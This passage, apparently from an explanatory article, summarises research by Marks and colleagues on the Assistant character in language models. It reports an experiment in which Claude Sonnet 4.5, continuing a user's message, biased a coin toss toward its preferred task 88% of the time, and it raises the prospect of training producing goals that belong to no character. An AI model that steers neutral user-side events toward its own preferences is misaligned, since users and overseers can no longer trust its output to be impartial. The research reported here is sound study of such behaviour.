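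Another experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one. When Claude continued the message, the coin landed on the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model from before the Assistant training usually gave both results about equal probability. This could mean that the Assistant's preferences have spread through the whole model, or that the model has learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers.

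Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They expect that much more training after the initial stage could give a model goals that belong to no character. But developers greatly increased such training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find the account less useful that year.
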